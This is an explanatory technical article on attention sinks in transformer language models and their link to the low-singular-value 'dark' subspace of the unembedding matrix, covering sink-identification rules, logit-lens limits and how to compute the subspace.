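# Attention sink tokens and the low-singular-value subspace of the unembedding matrix

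## Attention sinks, the residual stream and the unembedding matrix

In a transformer language model, an attention sink is a token that receives a large share of the attention from many later tokens, regardless of its meaning. It is usually the first token, which in many models is a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker that is added to every text and carries no information about it. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models the first token often gets the highest attention weight in 98% of attention heads. Older language models such as BERT have sinks on their separator tokens, and vision transformers have them on uninformative background patches.

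*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) linked attention sinks to the unembedding matrix, which sits at the end of the model and turns its internal state into scores for the next token. People had previously treated the sinks as a quirk of attention alone. The paper studied Meta's Llama 2 models from 2023, with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### From tokens to logits

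A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given a sequence, the model computes the probability that each one comes next.

The computation starts with a lookup. For each position in the sequence the model fetches a vector from its embedding matrix (5,120 numbers long in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2), and this vector is the initial content of that position's residual stream. Forty layers follow. Each has an attention block and then an MLP block, and each block computes an update and adds it to the vector already there. No block overwrites anything, so at any depth the residual stream is a plain sum:

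h = embedding + everything the attention and MLP blocks have added so far

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the residual stream as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. An early component adds a vector, later components pick that vector up by multiplying the stream with their own matrices, and the information stays until some component adds its negative. The coordinates of the stream also have no special status: rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and the model behaves exactly as before. This is why so much of what follows concerns directions and subspaces rather than individual coordinates. (Trained models do have a few coordinates that stick out, since sink tokens tend to carry massive activations, extremely large values that always turn up in the same places.)

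Before each block, and once more at the end, Llama 2 rescales the vector with an operation called RMSNorm:

RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / √(mean of hᵢ²)

RMSNorm divides h by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight γ. One can fold γ into the next matrix, as Cancedda does, and then only the direction of h affects the next component. So if some component adds a huge vector to h along one direction, normalization shrinks everything else in h before the next block receives it.

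The MLP block works on one position at a time, and only attention moves information between positions. In Llama 2 13B, the MLP block multiplies the normalised vector by each of two matrices, giving two lists of 13,824 numbers. It passes one list through a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by the other list, entry by entry. A third matrix then maps the product back to 5,120 numbers.

The output of the last layer passes through the final RMSNorm and is then multiplied by the unembedding matrix, which has 32,000 rows and 5,120 columns. Each row corresponds to one vocabulary token, and the dot product of that row with the normalised state is the token's logit, or raw score. The softmax function turns the 32,000 logits into probabilities. Training adjusts all these matrices to lower the loss, which is the average negative log-likelihood the model assigns to the actual next token.

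### Why each head spends a total weight of 1

An attention block consists of several heads that run side by side, 40 per layer in Llama 2 13B. Each head multiplies the normalised residual stream at every position by three matrices of its own to get a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at position t, the head takes the dot product of the query at t with the key at each position i up to and including t (later positions are off limits) and divides by the square root of the key's dimension. That gives a score s(t,i). Softmax turns the scores into weights:

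a(t,i) = exp(s(t,i)) / Σⱼ exp(s(t,j))

The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight and adds up the results, and a fourth matrix maps the sum back into the residual stream at t.

Each attention weight is a share of the same total, so the weights always sum to 1. Subtracting the same constant from every score doesn't change the weights, because it scales the numerator and denominator of the softmax by the same factor.

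That is awkward for a head that is useful only on computer code when the model is reading a recipe. If all 1,000 tokens so far have a score of 0, each gets a weight of 0.1%, and the head adds the average of 1,000 irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. If one token instead scores 10 and the other 999 stay at 0, the high-scoring token gets 22,026 / (22,026 + 999), or about 96% of the weight, because exp(10) is about 22,026 and exp(0) is 1. The other 999 tokens share the remaining 4%.

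If the high-scoring token's value vector is also very short, the head adds almost nothing and is effectively off. Llama 2 fits this description. Cancedda found that in every head, the first token's contribution, after the value and output matrices are applied, is much smaller than other tokens' contributions.

Sinks are usually explained by heads needing a way to add nothing to the output, and some newer models offer a rough check on this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b includes an extra learned term in each head's softmax total with no value vector behind it, so attention placed there adds nothing to the head's output. According to *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026), the model puts 34% to 48% of its attention there, which is about what one would expect if heads often have nothing useful to add. Results with output gates fit the explanation less well. A gate lets a head multiply its output down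 to zero, which should make a sink unnecessary, yet in the small pilot models of *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), adding one lowered attention to the sink by only 17%, within the variation between training runs. The need to add nothing therefore probably explains a good part of why sinks exist, but perhaps not all of it.

### What happened when the first tokens left the window

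The term "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which addresses a memory problem in long conversations. A model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, so the store keeps growing. An obvious way to limit it is a sliding window, which keeps the most recent tokens and drops the oldest. This works until the window drops the first tokens of the conversation, and then the model's performance collapses.

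On a book of 65,000 tokens, Llama-2-13B had a perplexity of 5,158 when its cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, and 5.40 when it held the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and can be thought of as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. Uniform random guessing would give 32,000.

The content of a book's opening tokens matters little to their role as attention sinks. When Xiao and colleagues replaced the original first four tokens with four linebreaks, perplexity was 5.60. They also tried a slow method that recomputes the whole window from scratch for every new token. It performed well even though the window no longer contained the book's opening, because recomputation gives the window a new first token, which can take over as the sink.

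In the last example, removing the sink raises the weight on each of the other 999 tokens 23-fold. A head that was nearly inactive now adds the average of 999 value vectors to the residual stream, and the same happens in many heads and layers at once.

How much this hurts depends on the model. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books while keeping different numbers of first tokens, with a total store of 4,096 tokens for Llama-2-7B and 2,048 for the others:

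| Model | No first tokens | First 1 | First 2 | First 4 | First 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3,359.95 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 | 9.54 |
| MPT-7B | 460.29 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 | 14.98 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 | 12.02 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Without its first tokens, Falcon got worse but still produced something like language, whereas Llama 2 no longer did. Llama 2 is an extreme case, and the finding about the unembedding also comes from it, so that finding may not generalize to other models.

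Llama 2 is also the only model in the table that needs more than one initial token kept. Xiao and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. Meta's pipeline added the BOS token before cutting the text into chunks, so the first token of a chunk was usually more or less random. To test this explanation, they trained models with 160 million parameters. An ordinary model reached a perplexity of 18.49 with one initial token kept and 18.05 with four. A model trained with the same learned placeholder token at the start of every sample reached 18.01 with only that token kept, and keeping more tokens did not help.

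A token can become a sink because of its position, as the linebreak result suggests, or because of its identity. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) describes an experiment that swaps the BOS token with the token at position 16. The BOS token still acts as a sink at position 16, and the first position remains a sink without it. In Llama-2-7B, the first position's score on the paper's sink measure falls only from 0.93 to 0.92.

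In 2026 engineers both exploit attention sinks and design around them. In *Sliding-window beats linear attention*, Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues (2026) kept four sink tokens in a 64-token window and retained 99% of the average score on six short benchmarks without retraining. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with a learned sink term in the softmax, much like the one in gpt-oss.

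### Singular values, and what the logit lens misses

None of this involves the unembedding yet. To see how it comes in, one needs a way to say how strongly a matrix responds to a given direction, and the standard tool is the singular value decomposition. It splits any matrix W into three factors:

W = UΣVᵀ

For the unembedding, the columns of V are directions in the residual stream, all of length 1 and at right angles to each other. These are the right singular directions v₁, v₂ and so on, 5,120 of them in Llama 2 13B. Σ holds one number for each direction, its singular value σᵢ, in order from largest to smallest. The columns of U are patterns over the 32,000 logits, again of length 1 and at right angles. Multiplying a vector h by W then amounts to this:

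Wh = Σᵢ σᵢ (vᵢ · h) uᵢ

The logits are the sum of the patterns uᵢ, each multiplied by σᵢ and by the component of h along vᵢ. Moving h by a distance of 1 along vᵢ moves the logits by a distance of σᵢ.

Suppose there are two directions, with singular values 10 and 0.1, and h has 3 units along the first and 4 along the second. The output is then 30 units of the first pattern and 0.4 of the second. More of h lies along the second direction, but that direction contributes very little to the output. Cancedda calls the directions with the smallest singular values "dark", by analogy with dark matter. Most work on this topic defines the dark subspace as the span of the bottom 5% of directions.

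A vector could hide there from one of the most popular tools in interpretability, the research that tries to reverse engineer trained models. The tool is the logit lens, which dates from 2020. It takes the residual stream at some intermediate layer ℓ and treats it as if it were the final one:

logits at layer ℓ = W · RMSNorm(h at layer ℓ)

where W is the unembedding. *What do your logits know?* (2026) explains the result as the model's prediction at that layer, on the assumption that later layers add nothing more. The appeal is obvious. The lens needs no training, and it turns an opaque list of 5,120 numbers into a ranking of words.

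The logit lens can go wrong because layers need not encode things in the same way. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that it fails to give plausible predictions for models such as BLOOM and GPT Neo, and attributes part of the difficulty to features whose representation drifts from layer to layer. The tuned lens corrects for this drift by training a small map from each layer's format to the last layer's, which is applied before the unembedding.

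The logit lens would miss part of the residual stream even if every layer used the same format. The component along vᵢ is multiplied by σᵢ on its way to the logits, so when σᵢ is tiny, it contributes almost nothing to them. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (Kuleshova, Volodichev et al., 2026) makes this point about the logit lens. A token could have an enormous component in the dark subspace, and the lens would show it only indirectly. RMSNorm divides by the size of the whole vector, so a large dark component shrinks the visible part, which moves the logits closer together and makes the prediction look less certain.

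Directions with small singular values, called "dark" because they move the logits little as a whole, can still matter for the output. A singular value measures movement over all 32,000 logits, counted equally, but a prediction usually depends on the gaps between two or three plausible tokens. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) gives the example of "She poured the milk into the", where "cup" and "glass" are both likely and a small change in the difference between their logits changes the prediction. In ten models, changes to the final state along the bottom 5% of directions moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but on average altered the prediction several times as much.

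With these tools, Cancedda found that the residual stream of the first token in Llama 2 lies almost entirely in the dark subspace from an early layer until the last few. Removing the dark directions sharply increased the loss, mostly by disrupting the first token, which depends on those directions to act as an attention sink.

Cancedda studied only the Llama 2 models before instruction tuning, and noted that other models might build their sinks differently or have none. It is also unclear how much the finding depends on definitions, such as how much attention makes a token a sink, or why the subspace should contain 5% of the directions. That is 256 of 5,120, which seems like a lot for one vector that is the same in every text. A sink needs a key that scores high with most queries and a value that has little effect. Neither requirement obviously involves the unembedding matrix, so it is not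 clear why training puts the vector in this subspace.

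## Identifying which tokens are attention sinks

Testing whether sinks lie in the dark subspace first requires a rule for identifying sinks. A sink is defined as a token that receives a large share of attention from many later tokens, but the definition does not specify how large the share must be or how many tokens are enough. Researchers use several rules, which can pick different tokens in the same text.

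### Mean attention and total attention

A widely used measure comes from Gu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. For one head and a text of T tokens, it averages the attention that token k gets from itself and from every later token:

α(k) = (A(k,k) + A(k+1,k) + … + A(T,k)) / (T − k + 1)

Here A(i,k) is the attention weight from token i to token k. A head has a sink at k if α(k) is above 0.3. The model's score for a position is the share of its heads, across all layers, that have a sink there. Gu and colleagues report first-position scores of 77.0% for GPT2-XL, 92.5% for Llama 2 7B, 91.7% for Llama 2 13B and 99.0% for Llama 3 8B.

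They say there is no principled way to find the best threshold. They chose 0.3 because it is strict and makes the score fairly insensitive to text length, but length still matters, so they recommend fixing it, for example at 64 tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, the first token gets a weight of 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second token, 1/3 from the third and so on, which averages 0.074 over 64 tokens but only 0.004 over 2,048. A threshold of 0.3 is about 4 times that average in the short text and 75 times in the long one.

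The exact threshold seems to matter less for comparisons. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* repeated its main experiments with thresholds from 0.2 to 0.5 and found the same trends. Mamba has no ordinary attention, so *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) applies the formula to attention-like matrices for each channel, with a threshold of 0.3.

A model can score zero even when it can still form sinks. When Gu and colleagues fed Llama 2 7B random tokens, its score stayed at 90.1%, but when they repeated a single token throughout the text, it dropped to 0. They prove that in models of this kind, identical tokens at the start of a text all have the same hidden states. Every copy then has massive activations and acts as a sink, so attention is spread across the copies and no single one stands out.

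The survey by Su and colleagues gives a rule based on totals. Token j is a sink if

A(1,j) + A(2,j) + … + A(L,j) > τ · μ

where L is the length of the text and μ is the average of this total over all tokens. The survey's example value for τ is 1,000, which comes from An, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*.

Each token gives out a total attention weight of exactly 1, so the L totals add up to L and their mean μ is always 1. Comparing a token's total with the average therefore has no effect, and a token passes if its total is above 1,000. An and colleagues used texts of 2,048 tokens, in which the first token passes if its mean attention is above about 0.49. No token after position 1,048 can pass in these texts, because too few tokens remain to attend to it. In a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer, no token can pass at all, so short prompts need a far smaller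 τ.

A small example shows how the mean and the total come apart. Suppose one head reads "It rained. We left" after a BOS token, with these weights:

| Attention from | BOS | It | rained | . | We | left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 1.0 | | | | | |
| It | 0.9 | 0.1 | | | | |
| rained | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | | | |
| . | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | | |
| We | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
| left | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
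| Total | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Mean from later tokens only | 0.60 | 0.025 | 0.033 | 0.35 | 0 | none |

With a threshold of 0.3, the mean selects BOS, the period and "left". The total, with τ set to 2, selects only BOS.

Both tokens after the period give it 30% to 40% of their attention, so it looks like a sink. The total misses it because so few tokens can see it. The mean counts "left" as a sink, even though "left" receives attention only from itself. Averaging only over later tokens, with the same threshold, gives BOS and the period, which seems like the sensible answer.

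It is easy to mistake recent tokens for sinks because some heads attend mostly to the current token and its neighbours, and a token near the end of a text has few later tokens to bring down the average attention it receives. Gu and colleagues mainly score the first token, where this problem doesn't arise. A scan of every position should exclude the last few positions and each token's attention to itself.

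### High mean, low variance

Cancedda investigated whether Llama 2 has sinks besides BOS. In a plot of the attention matrix, some tokens appear as bright vertical bars because many later tokens attend to them. To identify these tokens, Cancedda selects a token at a given layer if the attention it receives from later tokens has a mean above 0.018 and a variance below 0.01. The variance condition is meant to exclude tokens that receive strong attention from only a few later tokens.

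On 405 English web prompts, the rule selects 12,236 of the 404,748 token-layer pairs in Llama 2 13B, or 3.0%. A token that passes in 20 layers counts 20 times, so 3.0% is not the share of tokens that are sinks.

The 404,748 pairs cover only 11,243 of the prompts' 13,268 tokens, in 36 of the 40 layers. Cancedda removed the BOS token and the last four tokens of each prompt. Removing BOS makes sense when looking for additional sinks, and the last four tokens have too few later tokens for a stable average.

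Cancedda dropped layers 0 to 3 because the sink is not yet in place there, which is true of the large vector that marks the BOS token but may not be true of the attention. Layers 4 to 39 contain 90% of the model's heads, so Gu and colleagues' score of 91.7% is possible only if some heads in the first four layers also give the first token more than 0.3 of their attention. The choice to include early layers therefore depends on whether one is studying the attention pattern or the vector behind it.

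A mean attention of 0.018 works as a threshold because BOS takes most of the attention. The prompts average 33 tokens, and the last token of a prompt that long would give each position 0.03, more than the threshold, if it spread its attention evenly. If BOS takes 80%, the other 32 tokens share the remaining 20%, or about 0.006 each, which is a third of the threshold. With prompts of 2,000 tokens, or a model whose BOS sink is weak, the same threshold would select a quite different set of tokens.

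The variance condition can also give the wrong result. A token that gets half the attention of one later token and none from 26 others has a mean of 0.0185 and a variance of about 0.009, so it passes, although the condition is meant to exclude such tokens. BOS in the table above has a variance of 0.048 and would fail, because a token that gets a lot of attention has more room to vary. Comparing the standard deviation with the mean would avoid both problems.

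Cancedda set the thresholds by hand so that most of the selected tokens looked like bars, and noted that the rule seemed more accurate from layer 15 on. Thresholds chosen this way are fine for collecting examples, but the 3% mostly reflects where they were set and is not an estimate of how common sinks are. The same applies to the threshold in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which leaves at least 96% of tokens unselected in the models studied.

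Cancedda suggested that a separate threshold for each layer might work better, though it would take more work. With one threshold for all layers, a layer in which BOS receives less attention will seem to have more additional sinks, because more attention is left for other tokens. Selecting the top 3% in every layer would remove this effect, but it would also label tokens as sinks in layers that have none. A per-layer threshold should therefore still be based on inspecting the layer, and any important result should hold when the threshold changes.

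The gpt-oss models alternate between full-attention and sliding-window layers. Once the first token has left the window, a sliding-window layer gives it zero attention weight by design, so it can't be a sink there. Yang and Song (2026), in *Before Attention Sinks Form*, therefore measure sinks in gpt-oss only at full-attention layers.

### Large coordinates

One can also find sinks without attention weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 2 7B has massive activations in only two coordinates of the residual stream, 1415 and 2533, at the starting token and at the first period or newline. These tokens also attract a lot of attention, so many papers look for these activations to identify sinks. This is convenient because fast attention code usually doesn't store the attention matrix.

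Sun and colleagues' criterion, as *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) restates it, requires a coordinate whose absolute value is above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. *See What You Are Told* (2025), which studies models that take images as well as text, starts from a fixed list of coordinates known to be large at sinks. It selects a token if

|x_d| / √(mean of xᵢ²) ≥ 20

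for some coordinate d on the list, where x is the token's hidden state. In a model with 3,584 coordinates, this means that a single coordinate accounts for at least 11% of the vector's squared length.

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, compared the two rules in Qwen2.5-Omni, an Alibaba model that handles video, audio and text. The median-based rule typically selected one token per layer. The fixed-list rule selected most tokens in the deeper layers, including those that showed a helicopter when the question was whether a helicopter was visible. The listed coordinates were large at many ordinary tokens in this model, so a list that works in one model may not work in another.

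Large coordinates and high attention often go together. An and colleagues, whose main model was Llama 2 7B, found that about 95% of the positions with activation outliers were also attention outliers, but this figure doesn't show how many attention sinks lack large activations. *See What You Are Told* acknowledges that its rule also selects some tokens that receive little attention, and argues that they do no harm because they contribute little. That is reasonable for the paper's purpose of moving attention away from uninformative parts of an image, but these tokens would contaminate a sample used to study what sinks look like inside the model.

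The attention and activation criteria can also differ on the layer at which a sink appears. In 50 prompts to Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Yang and Song found that the attention sink formed at layer 3 in 10 prompts and at layer 7 in the other 40. In all 50, a coordinate first reached 10,000 times the median at layer 6. The first 10 prompts therefore have a sink by attention but not by activation at layers 3 to 5, while the other 40 have one by activation but not by attention at layer 6. This difference depends partly on the strict cutoff, since lower ones picked up moderate outliers earlier, but the result was the same for every cutoff from 2,000 to 20,000 times the median.

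The more serious problem with activation rules is circularity. *When Graph Tokens Sink* (2026), which studies language models that take graphs as input, defines a sink token as one with a large value in certain coordinates. It then plots the average activations of the selected tokens, which necessarily spike in those coordinates because the tokens were selected for having large values there. Such a plot can show how large the spikes are, but it can't be evidence that attention sinks have massive activations.

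The same problem can affect studies of the dark subspace. If the large vector at a sink lies mostly in that subspace, tokens chosen by the size of that vector are almost certain to look dark. Cancedda avoided this by choosing tokens based on attention alone and then measuring their U-dark ratio, which was well above average in the later layers.

### First tokens, delimiters and secondary sinks

Su and colleagues also require a sink to carry little information relevant to the task, a condition missing from all of these formulas. A name that the whole paragraph is about may also get a lot of attention from many later tokens because it is relevant, so it helps to read the selected tokens.

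Besides the first token, attention sinks tend to be delimiters such as periods and newlines, and sometimes words with little meaning of their own, such as "and" or "of". In Llama 2, these additional sinks behave much like the first one. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Llama 2 7B Chat in which the 1st and 11th tokens become sinks at the same layer and remain sinks for the same number of layers.

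Wong and colleagues call these primary sinks, and found another kind that starts later. They had reasoning models work through competition mathematics problems and looked for tokens that received high attention at different depths. In a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, tokens 0, 1 and 2 were primary sinks. Tokens 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 looked ordinary up to layer 22 and then became sinks. These secondary sinks start mostly in the middle layers, get less attention than BOS, and last from 2 to 22 layers, the longest spanning about half the network.

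In larger models, the starting layers and lifetimes of secondary sinks cluster. Wong and colleagues call each combination of starting layer and lifetime a level, and count three levels in QwQ-32B and six in Qwen3-14B. They found secondary sinks in all the Qwen families they tested, but not in Llama 3.1, Phi-4 or CodeLlama. Qwen models with extra mathematical training had more secondary sinks than the corresponding base models. Secondary sinks appear at about the depth where attention to BOS is weakest. Wong and colleagues suggest that they may make up for the weaker BOS sink, but the only evidence so far is that the two occur at similar depths.

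A search that covers only the first position, or only short texts, will miss secondary sinks. If a secondary sink lasts for only two layers, it will barely affect a score averaged over all layers.

To identify attention sinks with little computation, Wong and colleagues compared each token's hidden state with that of BOS at the same layer and selected tokens whose cosine similarity was above 0.95. They adopted this rule because the sinks they had found by attention pointed in nearly the same direction as BOS. The rule misses any sink that points in a different direction, and because it selects tokens for their close alignment with BOS, that alignment can't be counted as a finding. The same tokens' low similarity to BOS before layer 22 is still a finding, because the rule doesn't require it.

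### Predicting a sink before it forms

If some sinks form late, the hidden states might change before the attention does. Yang and Song tested this in October 2026 for sinks at the first position. They defined a sink as forming at the first layer where at least half the heads give that position a mean attention weight above 0.3, counting only attention from the 17th token on. They also tried 24 combinations of thresholds and starting positions. The median layer of formation stayed at 4 in Qwen2.5-7B and 7 in Qwen3-8B, but ranged from 5 to 8 in GLM-4-32B and from 6 to 11 in GLM-Z1-32B, so in some models it depends a good deal on the definition.

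Sinks in a given model tend to form at a particular depth, so a predictor could do well from the layer number alone. Yang and Song therefore compared prompts only at the same layer of the same model. At each layer, they put the hidden states of all the tokens in a prompt into one matrix and computed its singular values. They summarized these with a few statistics, such as the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that the hidden states spread over. These singular values are different from those of the unembedding matrix.

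Current attention alone predicted whether a sink would form at the next layer with an average precision of 0.857, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Adding the statistics raised this to 0.913. A stricter test ranked prompts only against others at the same layer. In that test, the statistics added 0.107 for sinks forming within two layers and 0.053 within three, but gave no improvement within four.

The evidence is weaker than it appears from these numbers. Three of the four models contributed only one layer each to the next-layer result, and the estimate was negative in Qwen3 alone. On 372 further Qwen3 prompts, the gain for sinks exactly two layers ahead was 0.102, with a 95% interval from −0.035 to 0.223. Something probably does change in the hidden states two or three layers before a sink forms, but it isn't yet a reliable predictor.

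Yang and Song also changed the singular values after a layer had computed its attention, then observed the effect on sinks in later layers. Compared with random changes of the same size, an edit based on prompts close to forming a sink weakened later sinks in Qwen2.5 and GLM-Z1. In gpt-oss, an edit based on prompts with strong later sinks strengthened later sinks. So the geometry of the hidden states affects sinks, but pushing a model toward the state that normally comes before a sink doesn't necessarily produce one.

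The layer where the sink forms often varies little or not at all between prompts, which leaves nothing to predict. Llama 3.1 8B already had its sink at the first layer measured, and Qwen3 formed its sink at layer 7 on 499 of 500 prompts in texts of 256 tokens. In Qwen3.6-27B, sinks appear and disappear across layers. Of 50 prompts, 11 had a sink at layer 15, none at layer 19, 11 at layer 47 and none at layer 51. A list of sink tokens for a model like this has to state the layer.

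## Computing the subspace and measuring how much of a token lies in it

Once we know the sink tokens, we can measure how much of each lies in the dark subspace. The subspace depends only on the model's weights, so we can compute it once, without any text, and use it for every token and layer. The procedure involves several choices, which papers make differently.

### A toy unembedding

Suppose a model has a residual stream of only two numbers, a vocabulary of four tokens, and this unembedding matrix:

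| Token | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.1 |
| B | −3 | 0.1 |
| C | 3 | −0.1 |
| D | −3 | −0.1 |

A step of length 1 along the first coordinate changes the logits by 3, −3, 3 and −3. The logits move a distance of √(9 + 9 + 9 + 9) = 6. The same step along the second coordinate changes them by 0.1, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1, a distance of 0.2. The two patterns of change are at right angles, so the two coordinates are the right singular directions of this matrix, with singular values 6 and 0.2. (In a real model, each singular direction is a mixture of thousands of coordinates.)

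Although the second direction is the dark one, it alone separates A from C, because their first entries are equal. A step of 10 along it puts A's logit 2 above C's, which makes A about 7 times as likely as C.

### Preparing the matrix

Before decomposing a model's unembedding matrix, one has to decide which operations to include in the map from the residual stream to the prediction. The first decision is whether to include the final normalization's learned weights γ. Cancedda includes them by multiplying each column of the unembedding matrix by the weight for the corresponding residual-stream coordinate.

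Folding can change which directions are dark. If γ in the toy model is (0.1, 10), the folded columns contain ±0.3 and ±1, and the singular values are 0.6 and 2, so the direction that looked dark before folding now affects the logits most.

Trained models show the same effect in a less extreme form. In Alibaba's Qwen3 models, γ is close to zero on a few coordinates, and folding turns these into directions with almost no effect on the logits. Xu found two such directions in the dark subspace of Qwen3-8B and three in that of Qwen3-1.7B. When Xu replaced the dark part of final states with its average, these directions accounted for 43% of the squared length of the change in the 8B model and 38% in the 1.7B model.

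It is a mistake to project the plain residual stream onto the singular directions of the unfolded matrix, because those directions apply to the state after multiplication by γ. The projection mixes two coordinate systems and has no clear meaning. The singular directions of the folded matrix apply to the residual stream itself, up to its length.

The next adjustment is to centre the matrix over the vocabulary by subtracting its average row from every row. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax output, so a direction that raises all logits equally can't affect the prediction. Without centring, such a direction can look very important. If a step of length 1 raises all 32,000 of Llama 2's logits by 1, it moves the logit vector a distance of √32,000, or about 179.

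In the toy model, adding 5 to the second entry of every row changes no prediction, but it raises the dark direction's singular value from 0.2 to about 10, making it the largest. Centring brings that value back to 0.2.

For a real model, centring probably matters less than this example suggests. It subtracts only a rank-one matrix, so no singular value can fall below the next one in the original list, except the last, which can fall to zero. If the average row points mostly along the top singular direction, the smallest singular values hardly change.

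The last adjustment applies only to models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2 and Pythia. Unlike RMSNorm, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates before rescaling them. The normalized state therefore has no component along the direction (1, 1, …, 1), so the unembedding's response to that direction doesn't matter. Xu drops this direction, which leaves 2,047 directions in a Pythia model with 2,048 coordinates. One should also subtract the mean from an intermediate state's coordinates, because otherwise its length includes a component that LayerNorm would remove.

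With all three adjustments, the matrix to decompose is

W = C · W_out · diag(γ) · R

where W_out is the stored unembedding, diag(γ) does the folding, C subtracts the average row, and R restricts the input to states whose coordinates average zero. In RMSNorm models such as Llama and Qwen, R drops out.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, make the same three adjustments but count far fewer directions as dark. They found that neurons that change how confident a prediction is write into what they call the "effective null space" of the unembedding. *HARP* (2025), which describes a method for detecting hallucinations, uses the raw unembedding matrix.

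| Source | Folds in γ | Centres over the vocabulary | Removes the mean direction | Counts as dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancedda | yes | no | not needed | bottom 5% |
| Stolfo and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | bottom 12 of 768 (1.6%) in GPT-2 Small, bottom 1% in other models |
| Xu | yes | yes | yes, for Pythia | bottom 5% |
| *HARP* | no | no | not needed | bottom 5% by default |

*HARP* formally defines its subspace by singular values of exactly zero, but a trained matrix rarely has any, so the method needs a cutoff in practice. Kuleshova and colleagues define the dark subspace as the bottom 5% for the unembedding matrix, and their formula has no separate folding step. They used TransformerLens, the software library that Stolfo and colleagues cite for their adjustments, so the matrix they decomposed may depend on the options used to load the model.

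To test how much these differences matter, Xu reran the earlier comparison, in which changes along the bottom 5% of directions altered the prediction several times as much as random changes of the same length. Without centring, the result held in all ten models, with changes along these directions having 3.9 to 11.2 times the effect of random ones. With the raw matrix, it held in every model except the smallest, Pythia-70M, where they had only 0.71 times the effect.

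Leaving out centring therefore seems fairly safe, and leaving out folding less so. But Xu tested final states, and the dark part of a sink at layer 10 might be more or less sensitive to these choices. Computing the subspace with and without each step takes a few minutes and would show how much they matter for a given model.

### Getting the directions

A standard singular value routine would work on W directly, but W is large. For Llama 3.1 8B it has 128,256 rows and 4,096 columns. Xu instead computes the Gram matrix

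G = WᵀW

which has only 4,096 rows and columns. One can build it up from blocks of vocabulary rows without holding all of W in memory. The eigenvectors of G are the right singular directions of W, and its eigenvalues are the squares of the singular values. In the toy model, G has 36 and 0.04 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

Squaring the singular values makes precision important. A singular value 10,000 times smaller than the largest gives an eigenvalue 100 million times smaller, but 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven significant digits. The smallest eigenvalues, the only ones of interest here, would be mostly rounding error. Xu therefore accumulates G in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits.

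The directions are sorted from the largest singular value to the smallest and split into 20 bands of equal size, with the edges rounded where necessary. Llama 2 7B has 4,096 directions, so the last band starts at 19/20 × 4,096 = 3,891.2, which rounds to 3,891. Counting from 0, this band contains the 205 directions from 3,891 to 4,095. The last band has 256 directions in the 13B model and 410 in the 70B model.

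If V_dark is the matrix whose columns are these directions, the dark part of a vector h is

P h, where P = V_dark V_darkᵀ

and the rest is h − P h. P is an ordinary square matrix that one computes once and saves.

Two details can cause confusion when comparing results. Some software stores the unembedding with tokens as columns, a convention that *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) also uses. The residual stream directions are then the left singular vectors, but the subspace is the same. Vocabulary matrices also often contain padding rows that correspond to no real token. Xu keeps these rows, so they affect the singular values, even though the models give them a mean probability below 3 in 10 million.

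### Where to cut the spectrum

In the models studied so far, the singular values don't drop sharply where the bottom 5% begins, so that cutoff is not a natural choice.

Cancedda plotted the singular values of the unembedding matrix for Llama 2 13B. One is very large, and the rest form a long tail that falls only at the end. The 7B and 70B models have similar spectra. The top direction closely tracks token frequency, so much of what the unembedding does is raise the logits of common tokens and lower those of rare ones.

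By contrast, Stolfo and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small's 768 singular values drop sharply to near zero around number 755. The unembedding maps the last dozen or so directions almost to zero, so the drop is a natural place to set the cutoff. A 5% cutoff would take 38 directions, about two thirds of them from before the drop.

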